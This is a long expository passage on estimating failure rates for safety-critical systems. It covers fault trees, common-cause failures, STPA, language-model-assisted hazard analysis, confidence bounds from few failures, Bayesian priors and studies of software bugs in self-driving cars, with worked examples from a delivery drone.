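If the events are independent, the probabilities below an AND gate multiply. Those below an OR gate approximately add if they are small.

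1. Both navigation sources fail with probability 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or once in a million missions.
2. The emergency landing fails with probability 0.008 + 0.002 = 0.01.
3. The top event has probability 0.000001 × 0.01 = 0.00000001, or once in a hundred million missions.

The tree also shows which combinations of events are enough to cause the top event. Engineers call the smallest of these minimal cut sets, and they resemble the sufficient explanations that Yaacov and colleagues looked for after a simulated crash. This tree has two minimal cut sets. One is the failure of both navigation sources and the software, and the other is the failure of both navigation sources and the altimeter.

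A fault tree therefore covers the double failure that the FMEA left out, and it gives a probability. But it includes only the causes the analyst thought of, and one in a hundred million is so low for a parcel drone that the analyst may have missed some.

### Common causes and the beta factor

The first multiplication is questionable because the receiver and the camera share a regulator, so some of their failures will happen together. Engineers call these common-cause failures, and the beta-factor model is the simplest way to include them.

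Let p be the probability that one source fails on a mission, and let β (beta) be the fraction of its failures that come from a shared cause. The model assumes that a shared cause always disables both sources and that their remaining failures are independent. Each source then has a shared failure probability of βp and a separate one of (1 − β)p. Both fail if the shared cause strikes or if two separate failures coincide:

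P(both fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]²

With p = 0.001 and β = 0.05:

- the shared part is 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005
- the separate part is (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0000009
- the total is about 0.000051, or one mission in about 20,000

That is roughly 50 times the figure for independent failures, although only one failure in twenty is shared. Even if β were only 0.001, the same as p, the shared part would equal the independent estimate. So the more reliable the parts are, the smaller the fraction of shared failures that can make the independent estimate wrong.

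Adding a third source on the same regulator would barely help. If failures were independent, it would reduce the probability of losing all three to one in a billion, but if the shared cause disables all three, the probability stays at about 0.00005. Cutting β to 1%, perhaps by giving the camera its own regulator, would reduce the two-source figure to about 0.000011. Two copies of the same program are an extreme case of shared causes, because they share every bug.

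The drone's regulator also feeds the altimeter, which causes a worse problem further up the tree. If every shared failure is a regulator failure, the emergency landing fails as well, and the 0.01 in the second step becomes 1 on those missions. The top event then has a probability of about 0.00005, which is 5,000 times the original answer.

β is hard to measure. In 2,000 missions the operator would expect about four failures of single sources and only 0.1 shared ones, so a typical record would contain no double failure. The operator therefore has to borrow a value from similar equipment or rely on judgement. If β could be anywhere from 0.5% to 10%, the probability of losing both sources could range from about 6 to 101 in a million, and reporting that range would be more honest than reporting the single figure of 51.

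### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

A system can do harm even when none of its parts has broken. A presentation from INCOSE, the professional society for systems engineers, describes a spacecraft whose landing legs produced false touchdown signals as they unfolded. The software treated these signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The software requirements had not mentioned the false signals. An FMEA could include a broken leg sensor, but this sensor was working and had picked up a real vibration.

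STPA looks for such cases by treating safety as a control problem. A controller, which can be a computer or a person, gives commands based on the information it treats as true. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) calls this information the process model. The spacecraft's process model wrongly indicated that the spacecraft was on the ground, which led to the command to stop the engines.

The method has four steps, which Thomas (2025) sets out in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*. For the drone they could look like this:

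1. *Define the purpose of the analysis.* The losses to prevent are an injured person and a wrecked drone. One hazard is that the drone flies on without a usable position, and another is that it comes down on people.
2. *Model the control structure.* The flight computer sends commands to the motors and receives readings from the receiver, camera and altimeter. An operator on the ground can overrule it.
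3. *Identify unsafe control actions.* For each command, the analyst asks what happens if the computer does not give it, gives it when it is unsafe, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or continues it too long.
4. *Identify loss scenarios.* The analyst works out why the computer might act that way.

Applying the third and fourth steps to the command "land" produces causes that are in neither the FMEA nor the fault tree:

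| Unsafe control action | A scenario in which no part has broken |
|---|---|
| The computer does not order a landing when navigation is gone | The camera matches a new car park to a similar one on the map, so the computer accepts a false position |
| It orders a landing where landing is dangerous | The rule is to land at once, and the drone is over a motorway |
| It orders the landing too late | The software waits 60 seconds for the signal to return while the wind carries the drone towards an airport |
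| It stops the landing too soon | The satellite signal flickers back, and the drone hovers at head height |

In each case the code may do what its specification requires. Several of these scenarios would belong in a category for faulty specifications, which the Pentagon's list lacks. The car industry has a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise without a fault.

STPA does not produce probabilities, and Sulaman and colleagues point out that it has no step for ranking hazards by severity. To get a base rate, someone still has to turn each scenario into a category, with a rule for deciding which failures belong in it, and count how often those failures occur.

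### What different analysts find in the same system

If these methods produced complete lists, two careful analysts would produce nearly the same list for the same system. Sulaman and colleagues compared FMEA and STPA on a car system that warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver does not respond. One researcher analysed the system with STPA, and then another, who had not reviewed those results, applied FMEA using the same documents. The two analyses took about the same time.

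The STPA analysis listed 22 hazards and the FMEA 21. Together they contain 30 distinct hazards: 11 in both analyses, 11 only in the STPA analysis and 8 only in the FMEA. (The paper gives 13 in common because two of the STPA hazards each match two FMEA entries.) Unnecessary braking, listed in three forms, appears only in the STPA analysis, while failures in switching between manual and automatic braking and the attacker who imitates a measuring device appear only in the FMEA. Neither analysis included a human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that this is because the system involves little human input, though it does depend on how a driver reacts to a warning.

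They conclude that the two methods produce similar results. That is fair for the types of hazard, since both lists consist mostly of software and component problems. But FMEA alone would have missed 11 of the 30 hazards, and STPA alone would have missed 8.

Each method had only one analyst, so some of the difference may come from the analysts. Matching the hazards also took judgement. The paper counts wrong input from the object detection system as a hazard found only with STPA, and "erroneous radar and camera" as one found only with FMEA, though the two look much the same.

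The overlap can be used to estimate roughly how many hazards both analysts missed. The STPA list contains 11 of the 19 distinct hazards in the FMEA, or 58%. If its 22 hazards are also 58% of all hazards, the total is 22 / 0.58, or about 38, and eight are on neither list. This assumes that the analysts searched independently and that every hazard was equally easy to find. Obvious hazards tend to appear on both lists, which would make 38 too low, while missed matches like the radar and camera would make it too high.

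Other comparisons favour STPA more clearly. In one, Ishimatsu and colleagues applied STPA to a Japanese cargo spacecraft and found every cause in the official fault trees, plus some that the trees had left out. Sulaman and colleagues caution that people involved in developing STPA carried out earlier comparisons of this kind. Thomas's 2025 presentation offers a formal way to check scenarios for gaps, so even specialists in the method do not assume that their scenarios are complete.

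Comparing a list of possible failures with records of real ones is a tougher test than comparing it with a second list. Shebl and colleagues asked two teams from hospitals in the same English health trust to analyse the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. The teams divided the process into similar steps but identified different failures and gave very different risk priority numbers (RPNs). The researchers then compared the results with 22 incidents that staff had reported. Thirteen were of types that the teams had identified. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported problem.

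Staff don't report every incident, so 13 out of 22 is only a rough measure of coverage. The reports covered January 2006 to January 2009, and the researchers recruited the teams in 2009, so the teams could probably have found the missing category by reading their own trust's records first. An engineer listing causes for a drone should also start by reading past incident records, and should get a second analyst to use a different method.

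### Hazard analyses by language models

Language models could supplement human analysts at low cost. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that models completed STPA tasks "with a high degree of accuracy" on analyses built by engineers and researchers. However, a model's agreement with an existing analysis cannot reveal hazards that the people who wrote it missed.

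Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, used four language models to look for failure modes in software that plans radiotherapy. Experts had already published two such analyses of the software, which listed 68 and 290 failure modes. The models produced 190 candidates. The team discarded 44 as meaningless or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates, leaving 79 that the earlier analyses had not listed.

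Most of the additions were minor. The experts gave only three an RPN above 125, the threshold for high risk in an earlier study. The experts' average RPN for the 79 failure modes was 36 and the models' was 110, mainly because the models gave higher scores for severity and difficulty of detection. The highest-ranked addition was that staff skip a manual check because they assume the software has done it. An earlier FMEA had already listed "necessary physics QA not performed". Nair and colleagues argue that the new entry has a different cause, confusion about who is responsible, but a stricter reader might count the two as one. The team removed anything the experts had already listed, so the trial can't show which of the experts' failure modes the models would have missed.

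Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested omissions more directly in *SAFARI*, a set of 3,000 hazard assessments by certified car-safety engineers. All the assessments concern the same malfunction, in which a car produces drive force when it should not. Nine models, including GPT-5.5, received the malfunction and a traffic scene and had to describe the hazardous event. The benchmark therefore does not test whether a model would have thought of the malfunction on its own.

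Given a few worked examples, the models scored at least 0.96 out of 1 for identifying who was at risk, but only about 0.2 for matching the engineers' account of how the scene led to the accident. The models typically omitted bends, slippery surfaces, poor visibility and surrounding traffic. Some of these omissions may be due to flaws in the benchmark. In one printed example, the model did not mention that the road ran downhill, but that detail is also missing from the printed scenario.

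The models also rated the risk under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for hazards caused by malfunctions. Engineers rate how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in such a situation and how well people could control it. A table then converts each combination into a safety level from A to D, or into "QM" if ordinary quality management is enough. The models assigned QM to 14.9% of the cases that the engineers had placed in levels A to C. When Wu and colleagues asked the models to write out their reasoning first, the share rose to 41.0%. For level C, the highest in the data, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. A hazard wrongly rated QM stays on the list, but nobody has to write a special safety requirement for it, so the effect is close to leaving it out.

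Models may also miss combinations of problems, as an FMEA does. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (2026) reports how five models judged sensor readings, a narrower task than drafting a hazard analysis. The models were nearly perfect when one reading exceeded its limit, but they rarely or never gave a warning in 20 scenarios where several readings rose together while staying below their limits. A drone with weak satellite reception and a half-fogged lens would be a similar case, since neither problem alone would require a landing. Experts have not yet validated some of the benchmark's answers.

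The tools can add hazards of their own. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to software that uses a language model for safety analysis. The hazards it lists include an unlogged model call, a report emailed with unresolved validation errors, and a system description altered to steer the analysis. An accidental error in the description could also mislead the analysis. If the delivery drone's description left out the shared regulator, neither a language model nor a human analyst working from it would have reason to question the one-in-a-million figure.

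## Estimating a failure rate from few or no failures

The operator of the delivery drone could fly 2,000 missions without once seeing the satellite receiver and the camera fail together. That record does not show that double failures never happen, but it limits how often they can plausibly happen. To work out the limit, engineers need a model of how failures arrive. The usual choice is the Poisson model, which assumes that failures occur independently of each other at a constant average rate. If λ (lambda) is the rate per hour and T is the number of hours, then

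P(exactly k failures) = e^(−λT) × (λT)^k / k!

The natural estimate of λ is the base rate, k/T. The imaginary weapons drones had four failures in 8,000 flight hours, so their estimated failure rate is one per 2,000 hours.

With so few failures, the true rate could be quite different from the observed rate. A 95% confidence interval gives a plausible range. At its lower limit, the chance of four or more failures is 2.5%, and at its upper limit, the chance of four or fewer is 2.5%. Those limits correspond to 1.09 and 10.24 expected failures in 8,000 hours, or one failure per 7,300 hours and one per 780.

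| Failures counted | 95% interval for the expected number | The same interval as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 4 | 1.1 to 10.2 | 0.27 to 2.6 |
| 12 | 6.2 to 21.0 | 0.52 to 1.7 |
| 30 | 20.2 to 42.8 | 0.67 to 1.4 |
| 100 | 81.4 to 121.6 | 0.81 to 1.2 |

The relative width of the interval depends on the number of failures, not on the hours. Four failures in a million hours would leave the rate just as uncertain, in percentage terms, as four in 8,000. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report on self-driving cars (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), approximates the interval as k ± 1.96√k when the number of failures, k, is more than 30. To know a rate to within 20%, an analyst therefore needs about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 failures, which is more than most developers of a dangerous system would want to wait for.

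### The rule of three

With no failures at all, the estimate k/T is zero, which nobody should believe. The upper limit is still useful, and it is easy to derive:

1. The Poisson probability of zero failures is e^(−λT).
2. Find the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance: e^(−λT) = 0.05.
3. Take logarithms: λT = −ln 0.05 = 2.996, or about 3.
4. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore 3/T.

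The delivery drone flew 2,000 missions without a double failure, which gives an upper bound of 3/2,000, or one double failure in 667 missions. The beta-factor model's estimate was 51 in a million, about a thirtieth of that bound. The 2,000 missions are consistent with both that estimate and a probability ten times higher.

The bound's 95% confidence means that if the true rate were above 3/T, the test would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. This is different from a 95% probability that the true rate is below 3/T, which would require a starting belief about the rate. The conservative Bayesian methods described below supply one.

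Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to road deaths. The United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have no higher a death rate, a developer would need 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, and a fleet of 2,500 would take six months.

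The 275 million miles are a minimum because they assume no deaths. After one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles it would take to show that autonomous cars are safer than human drivers, rather than just no worse. If the cars' true fatality rate were 20% lower than that of human drivers, 5 billion miles would give only a 50% chance of showing it, and 11 billion would give an 80% chance. For a 5% improvement, the figure is 215 billion miles.

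Testing the rate of a more common event takes much less driving. Reported injuries occurred 77 times per 100 million miles and reported crashes 190 times, so the required failure-free distance falls to 3.9 million miles for injuries and 1.6 million miles for crashes.

### Adding up the causes

Waiting for failures in ordinary operation is slow, and much of the time passes in easy conditions. Testers can often learn faster by splitting the rate by condition, as with the drones that met jamming, and measuring the frequency of each condition separately from the conditional failure probability. For a whole list of conditions, the total rate is

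λ = r₁p₁ + r₂p₂ + … + residual

where r₁ is the number of times per hour that the first condition occurs, p₁ is its conditional failure probability, and so on through the list. The residual term covers failures from conditions that are not on the list, and estimating it takes other methods.

Suppose that a drone loses satellite navigation twice per 1,000 flight hours. Testers switch off the signal on 200 flights, and the drone fails on three of them. The line for navigation loss is then

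0.002 per hour × 3/200 = 0.00003 per hour

or 3 failures per 100,000 hours. In ordinary flying, the testers would have needed about 100,000 hours to see three such failures. Here they needed only 200 flights, plus a log long enough to show how often the signal disappears.

Both numbers are uncertain, and the uncertainty has to carry through to the product. Say the log covers 10,000 hours and contains 20 losses. A common approximation treats the relative error of a count as 1 divided by its square root:

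1. The relative error is 1/√20 = 22% for the frequency of losses and 1/√3 = 58% for the failure probability.
2. Errors in a product combine as squares, so the combined relative error is √(1/20 + 1/3) = 0.62.
3. The 95% interval runs from the estimate divided by e^(1.96 × 0.62) to the estimate multiplied by it. That factor is about 3.4.

The rate is therefore between about 0.9 and 10 failures per 100,000 hours. The approximation is rough with only three failures, but it is close enough for planning. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from having only three failures. A log of unlimited length would narrow the range only to between 1.0 and 9.3, whereas 2,000 induced losses with 30 failures would narrow it to between 1.7 and 5.3, so the testers should spend their money on more induced losses.

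The interval does not account for unrealistic test conditions. If the testers switched off the signal cleanly over an open field, but real losses involve flickering reception between tall buildings, then 3/200 applies only to the test conditions. How often the signal is lost can also vary from place to place, and in the case of jamming, the opponent decides how often it happens.

Each failure can count toward only one term of the sum, so analysts should give a combination of causes, such as jamming and a worn motor, its own term.

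### What splitting costs

Sorting a small number of failures by cause also spreads them over many categories. For example, 12 failures in 12,000 hours give a rate of one per 1,000 hours, with an interval from about 0.5 to 1.7. A coder who sorts them into the twelve categories of the earlier table might find five malfunctions, three coding errors, two cases of communications degradation, one of jamming and one of human error, with none in the other seven categories.

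Malfunctions now seem more common than coding errors, but even if the two causes were equally common, eight failures would split at least as unevenly as five to three about 73% of the time. The rate for jamming, estimated from one failure, could plausibly be more than five times the estimate or a small fraction of it. An engineer who moved the whole test budget to malfunctions because of this table would be responding mostly to chance.

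Adding the bounds for empty categories can also mislead. By the rule of three, each of the seven could have a rate of up to 0.25 per 1,000 hours. These bounds add up to 1.75, which is more than the estimated rate from all causes. But the seven categories together also had no failures, so their combined rate has the same bound of 0.25. The seven rates are unlikely to all be near their limits at once. Anyone who needs an upper limit for a group of causes should therefore merge the categories before calculating the bound.

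Tests that deliberately induce one cause of failure partly make up for the loss, because they add evidence about that cause that the field record does not contain. But testers cannot induce every cause safely or cheaply, so the estimates will often be weakest for the causes they couldn't test.

### Correcting for miscoded causes

The counts also contain coding mistakes. Suppose that, on a set of cases with trusted answers, coders recognised 80% of the spoofing cases and wrongly labelled 5% of the other failures as spoofing. If x is the true share of spoofing, the share that the coders report is

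observed share = 0.80x + 0.05(1 − x)

If they report 10%, then 0.10 = 0.05 + 0.75x, and x is about 6.7%. Of 1,000 failures, about 67 would really be spoofing. The coders would correctly label 53 of those as spoofing but also mislabel 47 of the other 933, so almost half of the 100 failures labeled as spoofing would have another cause.

Coders report too many spoofing cases, even though they miss one in five, because most failures have other causes and the coders mislabel 5% of those as spoofing. The same thing will happen with any rare category, so the false-label rate needs the most careful measurement. If it were 3% instead of 5%, the corrected share would be 9.1%, and if it were 8%, the share would be 2.8%.

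Correcting for coding mistakes does not remove the uncertainty from small numbers. If the 10% came from 10 cases among 100 failures, the 95% interval for the observed share is about 5% to 18%. After correction, the interval is zero to about 17%. With fewer failures, the corrected share can be negative, which means that all the observed cases in the category could be coding mistakes.

### Why testing cannot show extremely low rates

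The methods described so far work for rates like one failure per thousand hours. Civil aviation engineers have worked to a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. In 1993 two pairs of computer scientists argued that no feasible amount of testing could show that software meets this requirement.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long testers would wait to see a failure in a system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion on a 10-hour mission. The system's mean time to failure is 10 billion hours, so testers with one copy should expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they should still expect to wait 114 years.

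Butler and Finelli then considered two shortcuts. One, the reliability growth model, predicts the failure rate from the pattern of bugs that testers have already found and fixed. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed the first six bugs. Extending that trend, they calculated that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the data, this time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

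The second shortcut is to have three teams separately write versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. The same multiplication gave the wrong answer for the drone's receiver and camera. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. They found far more coincident failures than independent failures would produce, because different teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs.

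Butler and Finelli mainly argue that testing cannot establish independence at these levels either. Suppose each version fails once per 100,000 hours and two fail together once per 10 million hours. A century of testing would most likely contain no joint failure, and the testers might conclude that the versions are independent. They would then calculate a failure rate about 300 times too low.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. An observer who starts out knowing nothing about a program, and then sees it run for t₀ hours without failure, should give it this chance of surviving a further t hours:

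P(no failure for t more hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has a 99% chance of surviving the next 10 hours but only a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000. For an observer to give it a 50% chance of surviving another billion hours, they need to have already seen it run for a billion hours without a failure.

They also explained that debugging gives diminishing returns because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, and those that remain rarely cause failures. Data from some large systems suggested that about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Using a good development method does not provide enough evidence either. If a method has succeeded on all of its n previous projects, an observer with no other knowledge should expect it to succeed on the next with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 90% after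 eight successes.

The arithmetic in both papers still holds, but the lowest failure rate anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much evidence they can gather. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini complained that other writers had attributed to them a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. A survey robot that is allowed to fail once per 1,000 hours needs only 3,000 hours without a failure, which a small fleet could complete in a few months.

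According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the committee behind IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at the standard's strictest safety level but also recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Starting from a prior belief

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. A Bayesian analysis combines their earlier beliefs, called the prior, with the test results. But the prior must be a complete probability distribution over possible failure rates, and hardly anyone can justify one.

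*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and Flynn, 2019) applies conservative Bayesian inference to self-driving cars. In this method, the assessor states only a few beliefs, and the analyst considers every distribution that fits them and uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

Suppose an assessor has confidence θ (theta) that a car's fatality rate is no higher than some ambitious goal ε (epsilon), and wants to show that it is below a less demanding limit p. After T miles without a death, the least favourable distribution puts the good cases exactly at ε and the bad ones just above p. The confidence that the rate is no higher than p is then at least

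θe^(−εT) / [θe^(−εT) + (1 − θ)e^(−pT)]

Let p be the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and let ε be a tenth of p. The table shows how many miles without a death are needed to raise the confidence to 95%.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most a tenth of the human rate | Failure-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 70% | 214 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 94% | 20 million |

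A strong prior greatly reduces the driving needed, but a weak one can require more miles than the 275 million from the rule of three. The assessor also needs some prior confidence that the failure rate is lower than the limit p. If the only prior belief is 90% confidence that the car is no worse than human drivers, then ε equals p and the worst-case confidence stays at 90% however far the car drives.

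The method therefore needs a prior that somebody can justify. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a developer who starts from ignorance would have to show that eight comparable earlier products all met the goal in order to claim 90% confidence. Confidence based on analysis alone deserves suspicion too. Strigini observed in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025) that expensive analyses supporting claims of very improbable accidents are "so often wrong".

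A more cautious use of the method is to release a system in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a scheme called "confidence bootstrapping", in which the operator calculates a conservative probability that the system will run without failure for a limited period. The operator starts with a small deployment to contain the risk and expands it as safe operation raises that probability. This limits the harm if the operator is wrong about the system's safety, but it does not prove an extremely low failure rate before release.

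### Getting more failures out of each test

Accelerated testing makes failures happen sooner. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes three methods: running more tasks per day, feeding in corrupted or hostile inputs, and making the surroundings harsher, for example with bad weather or broken software tools.

Running more tasks per day works best for systems that normally sit idle. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a program receives one input a day and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, testing it to their one-in-a-billion standard would take 1.3 years instead of more than a million years. A flight control computer handles ten or more inputs every second, so testers have no idle time to skip.

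Testing under harsher conditions helps estimate a failure rate only if it produces the same failures that happen in service and the testers know how much faster they occur. Engineers can often establish both for a bearing by increasing the load. As Littlewood and Strigini pointed out, software usually has no equivalent of load, because it fails on particular combinations of events rather than under too much of any one thing. Hostile inputs help find weaknesses, but 50 failures in 1,000 hostile tests do not show how often the system would fail on ordinary inputs.

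In a simulator, testers can produce a rare condition on purpose and correct for its rarity afterwards. This is the idea behind importance sampling, one of the main techniques of rare-event simulation. Suppose severe gusts strike the delivery drone on one mission in 10,000. The testers simulate 10,000 missions with severe gusts, and the drone crashes on 100 of them, or 1%. Gusts therefore cause a crash on 0.01 × 1/10,000 of real missions, or one in a million. If the testers simulated missions at random instead, they would need about 100 million runs to see as many crashes caused by gusts.

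The testers have to trust both the simulator and the assumed frequency of gusts. If gusts actually occur on one mission in 1,000, the true crash rate is ten times the estimate, and extra runs would not reveal the error. Cheap computing makes this problem more important. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in a 2011 paper that very extensive simulated testing had become feasible, but that the doubt now concerned the test equipment and the "oracle", the program or person that decides whether each output was correct.

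A developer can instead count less severe events that happen more often, such as crashes rather than deaths. Human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for every death, so a developer could measure the crash rate and divide by 174 to estimate the death rate. This assumes that the ratio is the same for the machine. A car with 80% fewer crashes, each five times as likely to kill, would cause as many deaths as human drivers. The ratio could easily differ, because a computer may avoid the minor bumps of distracted drivers and still fail at high speed in ways that people wouldn't.

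The problem is worse for disengagements, in which a self-driving car leaves autonomous mode, often because a human takes over. Pan and colleagues warn that disengagement counts depend on human judgement and leave out dangerous behaviour that nobody interrupted. They advise against pooling disengagements with collisions unless the analyst also models severity.

### When failures come in clusters

The Poisson model assumes that one failure does not make another more likely. But a single snowstorm can stop many cars that run the same software, and a drone that fails in a foggy valley will probably fail there again the next morning.

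Pan and colleagues measured the effect in 479 disengagements that four companies reported in California between December 2017 and November 2019. For each company, they calculated the ratio of the month-to-month scatter to the scatter a Poisson model predicts, so a ratio of 1 means the model fits. The ratio was close to 1 for Cruise (1.09) and Zoox (1.12), but it was 2.03 for Waymo and 2.99 for Pony AI.

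To allow for this, an analyst multiplies the standard error by the square root of the ratio (about 1.4 for Waymo). Waymo's 224 disengagements therefore carry about as much information as 110 independent ones. Its disengagement rate per mile appeared to fall by about 2% a month. The fall was close to statistically significant with the Poisson error, but well short of it with the corrected error. The improvements at Cruise (about 7% a month) and Pony AI (about 14%) remained significant. Pan and colleagues note that the correction increases the standard error but does not explain the scatter, which could come from changes in the fleet or its routes.

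Test runs without a failure are also weaker evidence of reliability when failures cluster. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models this with two probabilities, that a run fails and that a run fails straight after a failure. If the first is 0.1% and the second is 50%, failures come in groups of two on average, and groups start half as often as single failures would if runs were independent. The chance of seeing no failure in 3,000 runs is then about 22%, compared with 5% for independent runs. The tester therefore needs roughly 6,000 clean runs, rather than 3,000, to claim with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

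### Software updates

Developers of autonomous systems rarely keep the software unchanged for long enough to collect these numbers. Strictly, a test result applies only to the version tested, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) makes clear. Suppose that Kalra and Paddock's fleet of 100 cars receives an update every month. Each version drives about 1.8 million miles, so even a month without a fatality shows only that the fatality rate is below 164 per 100 million miles, about 150 times the human rate.

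Discarding all evidence from earlier versions is usually too strict, because most updates leave most of the behaviour unchanged. But a bad fix can add a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini warned that the possible damage has no upper limit. The safest way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the new version for a long time without a failure, but frequent updates prevent this. Retraining a learned component makes a fix even harder to trust, because it can change the response to inputs unrelated to the problem the developers wanted to solve.

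Zhao and colleagues applied growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements, during which the company kept updating its software. They concluded that such models could help plan tests if their accuracy is checked. This modest claim is sensible because the newest version of the software may not follow a falling trend.

Other researchers have extended conservative Bayesian inference to carry evidence across an update, on the assumption that the new version is probably no worse than the old. The result depends heavily on that assumption. If an assessor is 95% sure that the old version met the limit and 90% sure that the update did no harm, the chance that either belief is wrong is at most 15%. The assessor can therefore be at least 85% sure that the new version meets the limit before it has driven any miles. Three more updates, each with the same 10% doubt, would reduce that minimum to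 55%.

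## Software faults and human error

A coding error is a systematic fault, so the only random element is which inputs the program receives. The failure rate therefore depends on both the program and how it is used.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a program in which the programmer had typed y[i] instead of y[j]. This one-letter error made the program fail on 1,297 of one million randomly generated inputs.

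### How a fixed defect gets a failure rate

The program was a simplified missile-defence system, and each input represented an unusual event on its radar. Knight and Leveson estimated that if such events occur every ten minutes, a million of them correspond to about twenty years of use. At that rate, the wrong letter would cause a failure about every five days. At a site with one unusual event a day, the same code would fail about once every two years.

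A program's operational profile lists the kinds of input it receives and how often each occurs. The program's failure probability per run is the sum of its failure probabilities for each kind of input, weighted by these frequencies, just as the weapons drones' overall rate was a weighted sum over missions with and without jamming.

Imagine a delivery drone with two defects. One makes it crash on half of its hilly routes, and the other on 2% of the flights that are in the air at midnight. Two companies buy it:

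| | Hilly routes | Flights at midnight | Crashes from the hill defect | Crashes from the midnight defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 1% | 20% | 0.5% of flights | 0.4% of flights |
| Company B | 40% | 1% | 20% of flights | 0.02% of flights |

The two defects are about equally bad for company A, but for company B one causes a thousand times as many crashes as the other. Testers who want to predict the failure rate in service have to draw their test inputs from the customer's profile, because if they give every kind of input equal weight, they will measure the failure rate for a pattern of use that no customer has.

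Some software failures look random even when the input is known. In another of Knight and Leveson's programs, one path through a function never set the result, so the function returned whatever was already in that part of memory. The answer was acceptable on some calls and wrong on others. The contents of memory were in effect a second input, which testers seldom record.

A short test easily misses defects like these. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before the main experiment, and a program that fails on 1,297 inputs in a million has a 77% chance of passing all 200.

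### A few defects cause most failures

Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that many bugs hardly ever cause a failure. In *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984), Edward Adams of IBM measured how uneven the rates are, using problem reports from customers running nine IBM products. For each product, he estimated how long one machine would run, on average, before a given defect caused a problem. He sorted the defects into eight classes, with average times between problems ranging from about 1.6 years to 5,000 years. He could estimate such long times because many customers ran the same software, which gave him enough hours of use to fit a model.

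In one typical product, 34% of the defects were in the 5,000-year class and only 0.7% were in the 1.6-year class. The 1.6-year class still caused about 65 times as many failures as the 5,000-year class, because each of its defects caused failures about 3,000 times as often. By the same calculation across all eight classes, the 2% of defects with the highest failure rates caused roughly two-thirds of the failures.

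Adams concluded that most of the benefit of preventive repairs comes from removing the small number of defects that cause failures most often. After that, a repair may not be worth the risk of adding a new error. The rare defects can still cause many failures in a widely used product. If a product has 500 defects that each cause a failure about once every 5,000 years on a given machine, and it runs on 1,000 machines, its customers will together see about 100 failures a year from those defects.

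### Bugs in two self-driving systems

Adams's result matters for anyone who uses bug counts to judge what goes wrong on the road. Garcia, Feng and colleagues (2020) published the best-known count for self-driving cars in *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs*. They examined two open-source systems whose code and change history are public: Apollo, led by the Chinese company Baidu, and Autoware, run by an international foundation.

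The researchers searched that record for accepted changes whose titles or tags contained words such as "fix", "bug" or "error". Two of them read each change separately and settled any differences. They identified 499 bugs, which they classified by 13 root causes, 20 symptoms and 18 affected components. Incorrect algorithms (139 bugs) and incorrect configuration (136) were the most common root causes.

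Many of these bugs could never have caused a crash on a road, including 49 errors in manuals and comments and 81 bugs that stopped the software from compiling or installing. The table shows the shares recalculated from the study's figures, first without those two groups and then only for bugs that affected driving, for example by causing wrong speeds or bad lane positions.

| Root cause | All 499 bugs | Without build and documentation errors (369) | Driving bugs only (140) |
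|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect algorithm | 28% | 38% | 50% |
| Incorrect configuration | 27% | 15% | 4% |
| Documentation | 10% | – | – |
| Incorrect assignment of a value | 9% | 12% | 12% |
| Incorrect condition logic | 6% | 8% | 12% |
| All others | 20% | 26% | 22% |

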